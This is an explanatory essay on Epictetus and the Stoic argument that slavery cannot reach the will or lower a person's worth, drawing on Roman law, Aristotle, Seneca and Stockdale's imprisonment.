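# The Stoic claim that slavery cannot lower a person's worth

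## Roman slavery, Epictetus and the Stoic school

Epictetus was a Greek philosopher of the first and early second centuries CE who was born into slavery in Asia Minor and later headed a well-known school in Greece. He belonged to the Stoic school, which had started in Athens some four centuries earlier. He taught that a human being's good lies wholly in the will (in Greek *prohairesis*), the faculty by which a person judges and chooses, and that no master can own it. If he was right, slavery can take a person's body, labour, family and legal standing without taking anything their worth depends on.

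The Stoic claim that slavery cannot lower a person's worth is easy to suspect because it would suit slave-owners well. Epictetus taught it as a former slave, though mostly to young men from the slave-owning class. The doctrine is easier to understand with some knowledge of slavery in their world and of what the Stoics believed before he joined them.

### What a slave was in Roman law

The jurist Gaius wrote in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius* (English translation 1932), a second-century textbook for law students, that all human beings are either free or slaves. A slave was property, and the owner could sell, hire out, pledge or bequeath a slave as he could a field. A slave could not contract a legal marriage. Anything a slave acquired belonged to the master (1.52). Many masters nonetheless let a trusted slave run a fund of money or goods, the *peculium*, and some slaves used it to buy their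 freedom. The fund still legally belonged to the master, who could take it back.

A Roman master had the power of life and death over his slaves, and Gaius thought this was so among all nations. He could flog them without anyone's permission. In court, judges as a rule admitted a slave's evidence only under torture. Gaius records two limits set by the emperor Antoninus Pius, who came to the throne in 138, after Epictetus had died. An owner who killed his slave without good reason became as liable as someone who killed another man's slave, and an intolerably cruel owner had to sell his slaves. Gaius approves because he thinks people should not misuse their rights, and he compares the rule that stops spendthrifts from managing their own property.

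An owner could also free a slave. The freed person became a Roman citizen if the slave was over thirty, the master had complete title, and the procedure was formal (before a magistrate, through the census or by will). If any of these conditions was not met, the freed person received a lesser status called Latin (1.17). The state charged a tax of one twentieth for freeing a slave, and Millar (1965), in *Epictetus and the Imperial Court*, notes two places where Epictetus refers to it.

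Gaius reports that under a law of 4 CE, slaves whom a master had chained or branded could never become citizens, however they were later freed. The same rule applied to slaves convicted of an offence after torture and to those sent to fight wild beasts. Once freed, they could not live within a hundred miles of Rome, and the state sold those who disobeyed back into slavery (1.13, 1.27). A master's punishment could therefore fix a person's standing for life.

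In the Roman lawyers' view, slaves lacked the power to act as they pleased. *Book I. Of Persons*, the Internet History Sourcebooks' English text from the emperor Justinian's sixth-century textbook, defines freedom as the natural power to do as one pleases except where force or law prevents it. Epictetus used the word "freedom" very differently.

### Aristotle's slave by nature

Lawyers could describe slavery without claiming that slaves deserved it. Aristotle came closer to that claim than any other philosopher, in *Politics*, written in the fourth century BCE. He said the soul governs the body as a master governs a slave, to the body's advantage. Some people, he argued, differ from others as much as body differs from soul, and the best that can come from them is bodily work. In the translation that Classical Wisdom prints, such a person has a share in reason "enough to apprehend, but not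 to have" it. Aristotle thought this person could understand and follow orders but could not direct his own life, so he was better off if someone else directed it. He admitted that war also enslaves people who are not of this kind, so his argument did not cover everyone in slavery.

Aristotle also concluded, in a passage reprinted in the sourcebook extract *Aristotle on Slavery*, that a slave needs only enough virtue to keep him from failing at his work through cowardice or lack of self-control. On this view the natural slave is a lesser human being, and owning him follows from that inferiority.

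The Stoics rejected Aristotle's starting point. They held that every human being has reason from the same source, the divine reason that orders the universe and that Epictetus usually calls Zeus. The Internet Ancient History Sourcebook sets Aristotle's lines beside a passage in which Epictetus tells an irritable master that his slaves are his brothers by nature and the offspring of Zeus (1.13). A student thesis by Funk (2011), *Epictetus, Stoicism, and Slavery*, explains the Stoic view that since everyone received reason, everyone had the same potential, and people came to differ only in how they used it.

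By showing that slavery had no basis in nature, the Stoics removed the best philosophical excuse for it, but on the whole they did not attack the institution. Rather than argue that slavery was unjust, they mostly argued that being a slave mattered less than people thought, the conclusion Epictetus made famous.

### From slave to teacher

There is little evidence about Epictetus's life. He came from Hierapolis, a Greek-speaking town in Phrygia, now in southwestern Turkey, and his birth is usually dated to the 50s CE. Millar cites an inscription according to which he was a slave from birth. How he reached Rome is unknown. His owner there was Epaphroditus, a freedman (former slave) of the emperor Nero and his secretary for petitions. Epaphroditus survived Nero's fall, but the emperor Domitian had him executed in 95.

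Life in such a household gave Epictetus a view of rank that few ancient writers had. He tells of a cobbler whom Epaphroditus sold as useless (1.19). By luck the man became the emperor's cobbler, and Epaphroditus was soon paying court to him and consulting him on business. Epictetus asks who had suddenly made the cobbler wise. The man's price and the respect he commanded had changed, though he himself had not.

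While still a slave, Epictetus studied with Musonius Rufus, the leading Stoic teacher in Rome. Musonius was a senator according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, but Cribiore, in *Listening to the Philosophers*, gives his family equestrian rank, one step lower. The evidence that Epictetus was a slave at the time is a conversation he reports (1.9.29–30). Musonius would test him by saying that his master was going to do this or that to him, and Epictetus would answer that such things happen to human beings. Musonius would then ask why he should plead with the master when he could get the same thing from Epictetus.

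Epaphroditus freed him at an unknown date, and he began teaching independently in Rome. Domitian banished the philosophers from Italy, probably in 89, and Epictetus moved to Nicopolis, a busy town on the northwest coast of Greece. He taught there until he died, around 135. He lived with very little. When a thief took his iron lamp, he bought a clay one. Late in life he adopted a child whose parents could not support it.

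Epictetus was also lame, and the most famous story about his slavery explains why. According to Celsus, a second-century pagan critic of Christianity, a master was twisting Epictetus's leg when Epictetus smiled and said that it would break. When it did, he asked whether he had not said so. The story survives because Origen quoted it in *Contra Celsum* to answer it. Origen grants that such firmness deserves admiration but says it cannot compare with the deeds of Jesus. He does not dispute the event, although denying it would have been the easiest reply, which is decent evidence that people generally believed the story by the third century. It is less clear that the event happened. Celsus tells the story alongside a similar one about the philosopher Anaxarchus, who told the men pounding him in a mortar that they were beating only his shell, and the philosopher who jokes under torture looks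 like a stock figure.

Simplicius, a sixth-century commentator, reports only that Epictetus was lame from an early period of his life, which fits a broken leg and an illness equally well. The *Suda*, a Byzantine encyclopedia, gives rheumatism as the cause. Epictetus mentions his lameness but doesn't explain it. Celsus does not name the master in the story of the broken leg, and Albert Watanabe, in the Dickinson College Commentaries, finds little evidence that Epaphroditus was so cruel. Funk calls Epaphroditus abusive as though this were settled, which is more than the sources support. Epictetus's philosophy does not depend on the story. He refers constantly to chains, whips and the rack, which a slave in Rome would have known about even if his master had never broken his leg.

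### The *Discourses* and the people who heard them

Epictetus published nothing. We know his teaching through his student Arrian of Nicomedia, who later became consul and wrote a history of Alexander the Great. In the letter that prefaces the *Discourses*, Arrian says that he wrote down what he heard, word for word as best he could, as notes for his own use, and that copies got out without his knowledge.

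Some scholars have doubted this. Theo Wirth argued in 1967 that Arrian had composed an idealised portrait, as Xenophon did of Socrates, and Robert Dobbin argued in 1998 that Epictetus wrote the work himself. Cribiore defends the letter. Epictetus read texts aloud and often stopped to explain them or question somebody, so a quick writer who used the common abbreviations could have kept up. Galen and several other ancient authors complained that some of their drafts had leaked, so Arrian's predicament was ordinary. Dobbin's theory doesn't explain why the text sometimes refers to Epictetus as "he". Cribiore's case makes Arrian's account believable, but he may still have tidied the notes. He is unlikely to have invented them, because the *Discourses* are in brusque, everyday Greek full of technical philosophical terms, unlike anything else he wrote.

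The Byzantine scholar Photius knew eight books of the *Discourses* in the ninth century, but only four survive. Most modern readers first meet Epictetus in the *Handbook*, a short set of extracts. Margaret Graver, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that the *Handbook* is at some points misleading about his motives. She also warns against drawing conclusions from what he leaves out, since half of the *Discourses* is lost and he never set out his views systematically. This matters because much of the argument about Epictetus and slavery concerns what he failed to condemn. But he repeats himself a great deal, and Graver thinks it unlikely that the lost books introduced any entirely new theme.

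According to Cribiore, Epictetus's students were about fifteen to twenty-five years old and came from prominent families. Two of them quarrelled over precedence, one claiming it as a consul's son and the other as a tribune. Many were headed for public careers. Epictetus mocked them for missing their mothers and regularly addressed them as "slave", which must have stung more when a former slave said it to the sons of senators. He also complained that they did not apply his lessons at home, and that war broke out there at once with the slaves and the neighbours. The surviving record therefore shows a freed slave explaining to future masters why slavery does not matter in the way they suppose. Nobody knows how he would have explained it to slaves.

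### The Stoics and what they counted as good

Zeno of Citium, from Cyprus, founded the school around 300 BCE and taught in the Painted Porch in Athens, the *Stoa Poikile*, which gave the Stoics their name. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, turned its teaching into a system in the later third century. Only fragments and reports of their books survive, and the Stoics whose works survive at length are Romans of the empire: Seneca, a wealthy adviser to Nero, who wrote about how masters should treat slaves; Epictetus; and Marcus Aurelius, emperor from 161 to 180, who read and quoted Epictetus. Epictetus looked back to the early Stoics. He names treatises by Chrysippus but never mentions Panaetius or Posidonius, the best-known Stoics of the period in between.

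Stoic ethics starts from a strict definition of "good". Diogenes Laertius, a third-century CE biographer of the philosophers, preserves the argument. Just as heat by nature warms and never cools, the good by nature benefits and never harms. Health and wealth are not goods, because they can harm people as well as benefit them; a healthy, wealthy man can do more damage than a sick, poor one. Virtue is a good, because nobody can be wise, just, brave or moderate to his own harm. The Stoics concluded that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else indifferent, including life, death, pleasure, pain and reputation.

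For the Stoics, an indifferent thing makes a life neither good nor bad. Critics could object that people who believed this would have no reason to eat, or to step out of the way of a cart. One early Stoic, Aristo of Chios, did hold that nothing apart from virtue and vice is preferable in itself to anything else. The rest of the school thought this absurd, since it would leave wisdom without a function. They called some indifferents, such as health, strength and sufficient means, "preferred". These suit human nature, and a sensible person chooses them when there is no reason not to. Cicero reports that Zeno borrowed the word from royal courts, where people called courtiers, but never the king, preferred or promoted. Virtue likewise has no place in the ranking, and no amount of health adds up to even a little virtue.

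Epictetus prefers to use examples rather than Stoic terminology to explain that the materials of action are indifferent but the use made of them is not. Ball players know that the ball is worth nothing, but they still run as hard as they can to catch it because they care about playing well (2.5). He borrows another example from Chrysippus: a foot, taken by itself, would rather be clean, but a foot with a mind would welcome the mud when the whole body needed to cross it. The ball example is much easier to accept, because a player chooses to play and a foot does not choose to serve the body.

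A person who always used these materials rightly, and from knowledge, would be a sage, someone fully wise and virtuous. The early Stoics recognised no state between virtue and vice. Plutarch, a critic of the Stoics, quotes their comparison with drowning, in which a man an arm's length below the surface drowns just as surely as one at the bottom. The early Stoics thought hardly anyone had ever been a sage, and did not claim to be sages themselves. Epictetus kept the ideal but concentrated on people who were making progress, himself included.

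The Stoics class legal slavery as an external, something outside the will. Funk, following the historian Peter Garnsey, lists it with illness, poverty and low rank. A Stoic may prefer to be free, as he prefers to be well, and may work to become or stay free. If he fails, he has lost something it was reasonable to want, but nothing the Stoics consider good.

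## The will, and why no master can reach it

Epictetus thought that no master could control a slave's judgments and choices. If a master could, classing slavery as an external would be little comfort. Epictetus's argument depends on a view of what happens in the mind between noticing something and acting on it.

Epictetus's word for the will, *prohairesis*, had been Aristotle's term for a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Epictetus regards the will as the real person. Inwood (1998) calls it "moral personality" in *Epictetus (AD c.50–c.120)*. On this view, a master who buys a slave gets the use of a body but not the person.

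### From impression to action

The process starts with an impression, which is how something strikes the mind. A slave hears his master shouting, and it strikes him that the master is angry and that something terrible is about to happen. He does not choose this impression. Epictetus allowed that even a sage may tremble or turn pale at a sudden danger (fragment 9). Animals act on their impressions, but human beings can first ask whether an impression is true.

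Epictetus trained his students to slow down at this point by telling an impression to wait a little, so that they could see what it was (2.18.24). *The Handbook* gives them a test (section 1). The student reminds himself that a harsh impression is only an impression, then asks whether it has to do with something in his power. If it does not, he should be ready to say that it does not concern him.

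The will then assents to the impression, rejects it or suspends judgment. Epictetus holds that people always assent because a thing seems true to them, and always pursue something because it seems to be to their advantage (1.18). Nobody can judge one course to be better for him and want another. He applies this even to Medea, who in Greek myth kills her own children. She believed that killing them was to her advantage and would not have done it if someone had clearly shown her that she was wrong (1.28.8). Epictetus thinks her passion came from her judgment, though most people would say it overpowered her judgment. He thinks fear comes from judgment too.

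Assent leads to an impulse, the mind's movement towards doing something, which the body carries out if nothing gets in the way. In the discourse on freedom (4.1, trans. George Long, Standard Ebooks), Epictetus questions a man to find where a person's control ends. The man says that nobody can make him assent to something false. He thinks someone could force him to want to do what he does not choose, by threatening him with death or chains. But he agrees that the threat would not work on someone who despised them, and that despising them would be that person's own act.

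The man then raises another case, in which he sets off for a walk and somebody stops him. Epictetus answers that this person has hindered only his body, as he might hinder a stone. Epictetus had never claimed that walking was up to us, only the impulse to walk. A slave whose master has locked him in a storeroom can still decide to leave, even though he cannot get out.

### Why only the will is "up to us"

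Epictetus calls something "up to us" only if nobody and nothing else can prevent it or force it on us. A careful man has some influence over his health, but he can catch a fever anyway, so his health is not up to him. In *Discourses* 4.1, Epictetus asks whether a man's looks, life, land, slaves, clothes, horses and family are up to him, and answers no each time. The *Handbook* lists opinion, impulse, desire and aversion as up to us, and the body, property, reputation and public office as not up to us. *Discourses* 1.22 adds parents, brothers, children and country to the second list.

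The *Handbook* counts desire and opinion as ours, so an Edinburgh master's dissertation, *The question of the Freedom of Will in Epictetus* (2009), cannot be right as it stands when it puts desires and beliefs among the externals. But desire is less secure than assent. In *Discourses* 4.1, a man objects that a stronger person can keep him from getting what he desires. Epictetus replies that this is so only if he desires something that belongs to others, and even tells him not to desire health. Nobody can force another person's assent, even if that person is untrained, but a person's desires are safe only once he no longer desires anything a master could withhold. Epictetus reserves the word "free" for people who have managed this.

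Epictetus also has a positive reason for singling out the will. You can learn from grammar how to spell the words in a letter to a friend, but not whether to write it, and from music how to judge a melody, but not whether now is the time to sing. Only the reasoning faculty judges both itself and the other skills (1.1). No other faculty can overrule it, and only reasoning can correct its own mistakes. He concludes that the gods have put only one thing in our power, the right use of impressions.

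The claim that a person's good also lies in the will is a further step. Epictetus argues for it in Discourses 1.22 by asking what would follow if the good lay in externals, such as health or land. People who lost these things could not be happy, and they would come to hate Zeus for allowing the loss. It would also be in their interest to take their neighbours' land, which Epictetus thinks is how wars and tyrannies start. This argument shows that it would be very inconvenient if the good lay in externals, but not that it doesn't. A critic can reply that bad luck does deprive some people of things that matter.

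Some Stoics may have agreed with the critic. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (English edition 1925), reports that Panaetius and Posidonius thought virtue was not enough for a good life, which also required health, strength and some means of living. A master could take all three from a slave. So proving that nobody can force the will would not settle whether a slave had lost something good.

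### The argument that nobody can compel the will

Epictetus never sets the argument out in numbered steps, but 1.17 and 4.1 together supply these:

1. Physical force acts on bodies. It can move, confine, injure or kill a body, but it cannot make anyone judge that something is true or choose to do something.
2. A threat gets a person to act only if he judges that the thing threatened is bad, and worse than doing as he is told.
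3. That judgment is the person's own act.
4. So a person who gives in to a threat does so through his own will, and nobody else has compelled it.

In *Discourses* 1.17, somebody objects that the fear of death does compel him. Epictetus answers that he is compelled by his own opinion that it is better to comply than to die. Long translates the conclusion as "will compelled will".

Suppose a master orders a slave to falsely accuse another slave of theft and threatens to flog him if he refuses. The slave has the impression that a flogging is coming, and he may be right. He also has the impression that a flogging is terrible and that anything would be better. Epictetus would have him stop at this second impression and remember what he learned when nobody was threatening him. In 4.1, a student whom a tyrant has ordered to say something shameful asks for time to consider. Epictetus scolds him for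 needing time, because the student had already agreed in class that betraying a friend is bad and that prison and death are not.

If the slave assents to the second impression, he will make the accusation. The master supplied the threat, but it worked only because the slave judged the flogging to be worse than the lie. If the slave refuses assent, the master can flog him but still will not have the accusation. The master can forge one or get one from another slave, but he cannot make this slave lie. One of Epictetus's examples is Lateranus, whom Nero had condemned to death (1.1). When Epaphroditus, who owned Epictetus, came to question Lateranus, Lateranus replied that if he had anything to say, he would say it to Epaphroditus's master.

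Most of what a master orders is not shameful, and Epictetus doesn't ask anyone to refuse it. He compares obeying such orders to playing a game at the Saturnalia, a Roman festival where the guests chose a king by lot and he gave them silly orders (1.25). If the king tells him to drink, sing or mix the wine, he does it so as not to spoil the game. If the king orders him to think that he is in a bad way, he answers that he does not think so, and asks who will make him. A slave could do ordinary work this way for forty years without giving up anything Epictetus cares about.

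The argument also explains why masters have the power they do. Nobody fears Caesar himself, Epictetus says in 4.1. People fear death, exile, prison and the loss of their property, and they love the offices he hands out. A master will attack whatever part of yourself you choose to guard (1.25). A tyrant who threatens a man's leg has hardly any power over him unless he values his leg above his will (1.19).

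### Not even Zeus

When someone threatens to chain him, Epictetus replies that the man can chain his leg, "but my will not even Zeus himself can overpower" (1.1.23).

One of his grounds is religious: human reason comes from Zeus and is, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*, "a fragment of God". Epictetus imagines a diviner who inspects a sacrificed animal and reads in its entrails that nothing can hinder or compel the human will. If God had made this part of himself open to compulsion, by himself or anyone else, he would not be God and would not be caring for us as he should (1.17.27).

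That argument will not persuade anyone who does not share the theology, and even within the theology it is incomplete. Zeus also cares about our bodies. In 1.1 he tells Epictetus that he would have made his body and property free from hindrance too, if that had been possible. So unless an unhinderable will is possible, Zeus's care does not show that he gave us one.

The other ground is logical. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to other limits that Epictetus places on Zeus, who cannot arrange for a person to be born before his parents (1.12.28–29) or make a body that nothing can impede (4.1.100). Likewise, he cannot make my will carry out a choice that is not its own, because a choice somebody else made for me would not be mine. The argument needs no theology, but it establishes less than it seems to. Even my cowardly choices are mine, and the argument does not rule out that Zeus, or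 a master, could destroy my capacity to choose or change the beliefs I choose from.

### Whether force stops at the body

The Stoics held that the mind is itself a body, made of *pneuma*, a kind of warm breath running through the rest of the body. On their own physics, then, a master's blows, hunger, or a great deal of wine can affect the part of a person that makes judgments. The claim that force acts only on bodies therefore seems to protect the will less well than it would if the mind were non-physical.

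The early Stoics disagreed about whether a person could lose virtue. Diogenes Laertius reports that Chrysippus thought people could lose it through drunkenness or melancholy, which to the ancients meant something closer to madness than to sadness (7.127). Cleanthes, who led the school before him, thought a wise person's grasp of the truth was too firm for them to lose it. Both were arguing about sages, and if Chrysippus was right that illness can undo a sage, ordinary people can hardly expect to do better.

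Epictetus wanted Cleanthes to be right. He describes an "invincible athlete" who overcomes money, sex, praise and the fear of death, and who would still win if he were melancholy or asleep (1.18). He wanted his students to train until their judgments held even in dreams and drunkenness (3.2). To explain how this is possible, he compares the mind to a bowl of water and its impressions to a ray of light falling on it. When the water moves, the light seems to move too, but it does not. Likewise, an attack of vertigo disturbs only the stuff that a person's skills and virtues are in, not the skills and virtues themselves (3.3.20–22).

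The comparison works for vertigo, because the attack passes and leaves the person as he was before. It works much less well for a permanent injury or illness. Someone who has had dementia for years does not still have his old judgments intact beneath the symptoms, and a slave whose master had beaten him about the head might be in the same state.

The immunity argument partly survives this. A master who wrecks a slave's mind damages the slave's ability to choose anything, so nothing the slave says afterwards is the choice to lie that the master wanted. But Epictetus also needs the claim that a master cannot take away the slave's good. If that good is a virtuous will, and Chrysippus was right about how people lose it, then a master can sometimes take it away through the body.

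### Threats, pain and Stockdale's test

The claim that threats work through judgment is easier to accept. Two slaves can hear the same threat and behave differently, so the difference must lie in them. In a note to his 1887 translation of Epictetus's *Discourses*, George Long agrees that someone who yields to a threat has still made a choice. He adds that Roman law nonetheless refused to enforce agreements made under threat. In his view, the law did this because threats defeat its purpose of letting everyone act independently, not because the person who gave in had no will. One can therefore accept every step of Epictetus's argument and still think that a threat affects a person's choice in a way that a court should undo.

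Pain is a harder case, because people feel it whatever their opinion of it. Epictetus partly allows for this, telling his students that they may groan when their head aches, as long as they do not groan inwardly (1.18). The outward groan comes from the body, not the will. But it isn't obvious what he should say about someone who talks under torture.

The best-known modern test of the doctrine is the imprisonment of James Stockdale, an American naval pilot. In his London lecture *Courage under Fire* (1993), Stockdale described meeting Philip Rhinelander, a Stanford philosophy professor, in his late thirties. Rhinelander taught a course on good and evil and tutored him privately every week. In 1965 the North Vietnamese shot down Stockdale's plane. The Seattle Times' *Stockdale* (1999) reports that he whispered to himself that he was "leaving the world of technology and entering the world of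 Epictetus". According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Man in the Corner Cell* (2013), he remembered on the way down the distinction between what was in his power and what was not. He expected at least five years in prison and spent more than seven there, much of that time in solitary confinement.

Stockdale told his London audience that a torturer could have a prisoner blurting out answers within minutes, some of them true. He thought a prisoner could control what happened before and afterwards. As his guards marched him to interrogation, he repeated to himself "control fear, control guilt". What Is Stoicism's *Courage Under Fire* quotes this line from the lecture, along with his conclusion that shame, not pain, brings a man down.

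This is evidence for something weaker than Epictetus's claim. If a prisoner's answers come out involuntarily, like a groan, then they are not his act and he has nothing to be ashamed of. If he decides to talk so that the pain will stop, then on Epictetus's account his will gave way by its own judgment. The torturer gets his answers either way, and quite possibly nobody, including the prisoner, can tell which of the two happened. No such case can refute the claim that nobody can compel the will, because whatever torture extracts counts either as not the will's act or as the will's own doing.

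Stockdale's experience also shows that the doctrine can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In a passage that The Culturium's *James Bond Stockdale* reprints, he explains that for Epictetus a person can be a victim only of himself. A prisoner who believes that, and who has talked, can blame only himself. Stockdale knew the danger, which is presumably why his chant was about guilt as well as fear.

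Stockdale was one man, speaking nearly thirty years after his capture, and he had advantages that few slaves had: officer's training, a philosophical education, and comrades. A fellow prisoner called Hatcher used a rat dropping to write out the last verse of Henley's poem *Invictus*, about being master of one's fate, on a piece of paper towelling and sent it to him. This support from another prisoner clearly meant a great deal to Stockdale.

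### Whose judgment it is

If the slave makes the false accusation because he judges the flogging to be worse, Epictetus calls that judgment the slave's own, but he does not mean that the slave could have judged otherwise at that moment. He thinks people cannot help rejecting what they clearly see to be false, and that a thief steals because he is mistaken about what is good, as his victims usually are too (1.18). This is why he wants us to pity thieves and not be angry with them. A slave who has feared the whip since childhood may be unable to see it as indifferent when it is in front of him.

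The judgment is his own in that it comes from his character. One objection is that he did not choose his character, and a slave's master largely arranged his upbringing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Epictetus would reply that reason can examine its own earlier judgments, so a person can improve the character he started with, even without a teacher. Epictetus tells his students to begin with small losses, such as a pot or a cup, and work up to the body (4.1).

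This seems right about what people can do over years, but it does not help much with a master who shapes a slave's beliefs without force or threats. Epictetus says that nobody can compel you to accept something false (1.17). But a master can lie to a slave, raise him from birth to believe that whatever the master wants is right, or sell anyone who might tell him otherwise. The slave then freely assents to a falsehood because it looks true to him, and the master gets what he wanted without compelling the slave's will. An artificial ruler more persuasive than any human would make this problem worse.

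### The open door

If flogging fails, a master can threaten something worse, and eventually death. As long as the slave thinks death is an evil, that last threat will work. So a person is secure against every threat only if he is willing to die rather than obey. Epictetus accepts this, and in Discourses 4.1 he quotes Diogenes the Cynic, the philosopher he most often holds up as a free man, as saying that the only way to freedom is to die content.

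He also claims, more troublingly, that nobody has to stay in a life he cannot bear. "The door is open," he tells his students. Like children who no longer like a game, they can stop playing, but if they stay, they should not complain (1.24). According to Diogenes Laertius, though, the Stoics held that the wise man would leave life only with good reason, such as for the sake of his country or friends, or because of unbearable pain or an incurable disease. Epictetus also disapproved of preferring death to hardship. When the senator Thrasea said that he would sooner die today than go into exile tomorrow, Musonius Rufus asked him who had given him the choice, and told him to learn to be content with what he had been given (1.1).

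The immunity argument requires only that a slave be willing to let his master kill him, and it would be better without the open door of suicide. If a slave may leave life whenever he likes, staying alive begins to look like agreement to his condition, and Epictetus draws that conclusion when he says "do not complain." But wanting to live is no evidence that someone accepts how he is treated. Most slaves went on living because they wanted to, or because other people needed them, and those are good reasons by ordinary standards. Even the Stoics counted life among the preferred indifferents.

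A slave's willingness to die also stops helping him when the threat is against someone else. Suppose that, instead of threatening to flog the slave, the master in the earlier example threatens to sell the slave's daughter to a brothel unless the slave makes the accusation. The slave's death would not protect her and might make things worse. Epictetus would say that her fate is an external and that the lie would be the slave's own. In 4.1 he gives the example of Socrates, who had a wife and children but faced his judges as if he had neither. When Crito, an old friend, urged him to escape from prison for the children's sake, Socrates asked whether his friends would look after them if he fled to Thessaly but not if he died. He could ask that because he had friends with money, but a slave in Rome could not count on anybody to look after his daughter. If the slave lies to save her, it is very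 hard to believe that the lie shows a weakness of will that training should have cured.

Many people are also in no position to choose death over dishonour. Small children cannot weigh one against the other, and some of Rome's slaves were small children, as Epictetus himself had been. Nor can people whose illness has taken away their judgment. Most healthy adults can, but Epictetus says very few are ready to, and he compares the preparation to a soldier's winter training before a summer campaign (1.2). He did not claim to have finished it. When somebody asks him in 4.1 whether he is free, he answers that he wishes and prays to be, but cannot yet face his masters, because he still values his poor body and cares a great deal about keeping it whole, though it is not whole even now.

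## Three senses of worth: shared, earned and self-set

Epictetus said that he was not yet free because he still cared too much about his body. If a person's good lies in a well-trained will, Epictetus had not reached it, and very few slaves or masters in Rome had either. It is therefore odd to say that a slave keeps his full worth, since on this view hardly anyone had much worth in the first place.

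The Stoics meant more than one thing by worth. They thought every human being has a shared worth that comes from possessing reason. A person can also earn worth, or goodness, by being virtuous, though in strict Stoic doctrine only the sage is good. Epictetus adds that people set a price on their own will, which shows in what they would sell it for. Slavery affects these three kinds of worth differently.

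### Shared worth

Epictetus explains shared worth by descent. Human beings have their bodies in common with the animals and their reason in common with the gods (1.3). Everything on earth grew from God's seeds, but only rational beings can have fellowship with him (1.9). Epictetus mostly draws conclusions about how people ought to think of themselves. He tells his students that if the emperor adopted them, nobody could stand their arrogance, yet they are sons of Zeus and it does not even cheer them up. When somebody asks how he will eat if he has nothing, Epictetus points to runaway slaves, who leave without land or silver and still find food.

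A sale cannot change anyone's descent. When a master protests that he bought his slaves, Epictetus answers that the master is looking to the laws of dead men and not to those of the gods (1.13).

Seneca argues from both descent and luck. Sententiae Antiquae's *Human Fortune and Slavery* (2023) translates a passage from his letter 47 in which he tells a friend that a slave comes from the same seeds as his master, and lives and dies the same way. He also recalls a slaughter after which men of the highest birth, who had been on course for the senate, became a shepherd and a guard at a country house. The argument from luck is weaker because it shows only that master and slave could easily have changed places, which would be true even if neither had any worth.

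In another letter Seneca says that a divine mind, by which he means one that is upright, good and great, may come to live in a slave as well as in a Roman knight. His point is that anyone might become good, whatever their legal status, though people often read the passage as a statement of shared worth, meaning that everyone already has something precious. He makes both claims in *On Benefits*, where he says that all people have the same origin and that nobody is nobler than anyone else except by having a better character.

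Epictetus sometimes talks as though people could lose their shared worth through their own conduct, but he seems to have thought that vice wastes a person's reason without ending the kinship. He says that people who side with their flesh become wolves, lions or, most often, foxes (1.3), and that a coward who needs others to plead for him is a carcass and a pint of blood (1.9). But when people call themselves wretched bits of flesh, he replies that they have something better and are neglecting it, and nobody can neglect what he no longer has. He also refuses to let anyone say that a robber ought to be destroyed, because the robber is blind about good and evil (1.18). If even robbery does not end the kinship, being sold into slavery certainly doesn't.

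### Goodness

Goodness is much rarer. Plutarch reports in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos* (*On Common Conceptions, against the Stoics*; Perseids) the Stoic view that the wise man is blessed and secure, while the foolish man is so full of evils that there is no room for more. Nearly all masters and slaves were foolish by this standard.

The claim that a slave keeps his full worth is true of shared worth. The Stoics claimed only that slavery neither gives goodness nor takes it away. A wise slave, if one ever existed, would have stayed wise when his owner sold him. An ordinary slave, like an ordinary senator, had no goodness to lose.

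Slavery can still affect a person's chances of becoming good. In *Seneca the Younger on Education and Slavery in the Ancient Roman Empire*, an Emory University thesis, Reed-Guevara argues that Seneca wanted everyone, including slaves, to have an education, and asks what this could mean for people who did not own themselves. In practice, a slave's education depended on the owner. Epictetus attended Musonius Rufus's lectures because his master sent him or at least let him go, and most slaves did not get this chance.

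A Stoic could reply that nobody strictly needs a teacher. In *Moral Letters to Lucilius*, Seneca tells his friend that it is foolish to pray for sound understanding when he can get it from himself. But Epictetus compares the human mind to a fig tree, which needs time to flower and ripen (1.15), and says that nobody should expect to learn the greatest art with little labour (1.20). Slaves had very little time of their own. The Stoics would have to class a person's chances of learning philosophy as an external, like money. That is hard to accept, because these are chances of becoming virtuous, and virtue is the only thing the Stoics call good.

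Epictetus also thought that nature gives people unequal chances. Not all horses become swift, he says, and not all dogs are good at tracking (1.2). He adds that this is no excuse for giving up. He will never be a wrestler like Milo, but he still looks after his body, and he will likewise do what he can with a mind he calls dull. This qualifies the claim that all people had the same potential and came to differ only in how they used it, since all have reason but some apparently have more talent for using it.

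### Why Zeus is no better than Dion

The Stoics thought that higher rank did not make anyone's goodness greater, even a god's. In *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* (*On Stoic Self-Contradictions*), Plutarch quotes Chrysippus as saying that Zeus may rightly hold his head high because his life deserves it, and that all good men may do the same, because Zeus does not surpass them in anything. In *On Common Conceptions*, Plutarch reports the claim that Zeus does not exceed Dion in virtue if both are wise. Dion was a stock name in Stoic examples and could stand for anyone.

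Plutarch was trying to make Chrysippus look ridiculous, and nobody can now check his report against the original. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus* reports that Chrysippus wrote more than 705 books, of which only some 475 fragments remain. But Plutarch names the work and book number, and his readers could have looked the passage up. The claim he reports also follows from what the Stoics believed about virtue.

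The Stoics thought of virtue as knowing how to choose well with whatever materials one has, and power changes only the materials. Zeus has a universe to arrange, while Dion has a household to run or, if he is a slave, a floor to sweep. On the strict Stoic view, rightness has no degrees, so if both use what they have rightly, they are equally virtuous. Epictetus makes a similar point when he says that a person learning to write must spell the name "Dion" as it ought to be spelled, not as he likes (1.12), and a correct spelling is equally correct whether an emperor or a slave writes it.

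Epictetus says in the same discourse that a human being's body is a tiny part of the universe, but that his intelligence is not inferior to the gods', because intelligence has no length or height. He does not mean that people know as much as Zeus. When somebody objects that he cannot attend to everything at once as God does, Epictetus asks who said his power was equal to Zeus's (1.14).

A critic might say that knowing more must make one's choices better, since a doctor who knows which drug is poisonous will choose better than one who doesn't. The Stoics would judge the choice separately from its result, so a doctor who takes all the care he can and picks the drug the evidence favours has chosen as well as possible, even if the patient dies. This is a reasonable view of blame, but it's harder to believe that the better-informed doctor has no advantage that matters.

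For the Stoics, time does not increase goodness any more than power does. In the Plutarch dialogue on Perseus, they hold that a man who is wise for a short while is as happy as one who has been virtuous all his life. It would follow that a slave who became wise an hour before he died had missed nothing. Plutarch thinks this contradicts common sense, and he mocks the Stoic who passes from the worst misery to the greatest happiness without showing any joy.

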